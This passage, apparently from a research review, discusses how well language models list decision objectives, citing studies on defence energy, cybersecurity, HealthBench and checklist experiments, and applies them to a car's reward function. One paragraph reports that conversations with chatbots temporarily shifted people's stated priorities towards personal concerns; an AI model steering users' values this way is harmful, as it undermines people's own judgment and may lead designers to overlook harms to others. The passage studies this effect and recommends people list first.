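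Simon and Siebert's results suggest that language models mostly list concerns that people often write about, whereas a team that asks for a list wants concerns it would have missed. The most complete lists were for energy decisions in a defence department, where the experts had taken their objectives from public documents that the model had probably seen in training. The model also proposed scalability for both defence energy and cybersecurity, although neither set of experts had listed it.

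Listing familiar concerns can still be useful, since the students in the decision experiments often missed ordinary objectives. A designer who forgot pedestrians would benefit from a list that mentioned them. An unusual hazard, such as a robot vacuum cleaner used in homes where people sleep on the floor, is a harder test of a list.

In EARS, Gemini 3 played both the stakeholder and the facilitator. The conversation added structure, but using one model for both roles is a weak substitute for a second opinion from someone with different experience.

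Lists improved more clearly when the model had new evidence. Giving the model reference answers raised the HealthBench score from 32.0% to 35.9%. In the checklist experiments, lists based on examples of good and bad responses led to a score of 75.3% for meeting every constraint, compared with 72.8% for lists based on the instruction alone. The researchers rated the example-based lists as more comprehensive, but GPT-4o rated them as less so, which makes it less clear that they were more complete. For the car, these results suggest giving the model residents' complaints or records of test drives before asking what the reward function omits.

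The order in which people and models list objectives also matters, because a model can influence its users. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that talking through a decision with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes temporarily shifted people's stated priorities towards personal concerns. Such a shift could make a designer less likely to think of harms to others. Simon and Siebert recommend that people write their own list first, obtain the model's list separately, and then merge the two, removing duplicates and means objectives.

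None of these studies counted how many new objectives each additional model contributed. The Seagate interviews made it possible to count how many each additional executive contributed. The same count across several models, and across several runs of one model, would show how quickly their lists begin to overlap.
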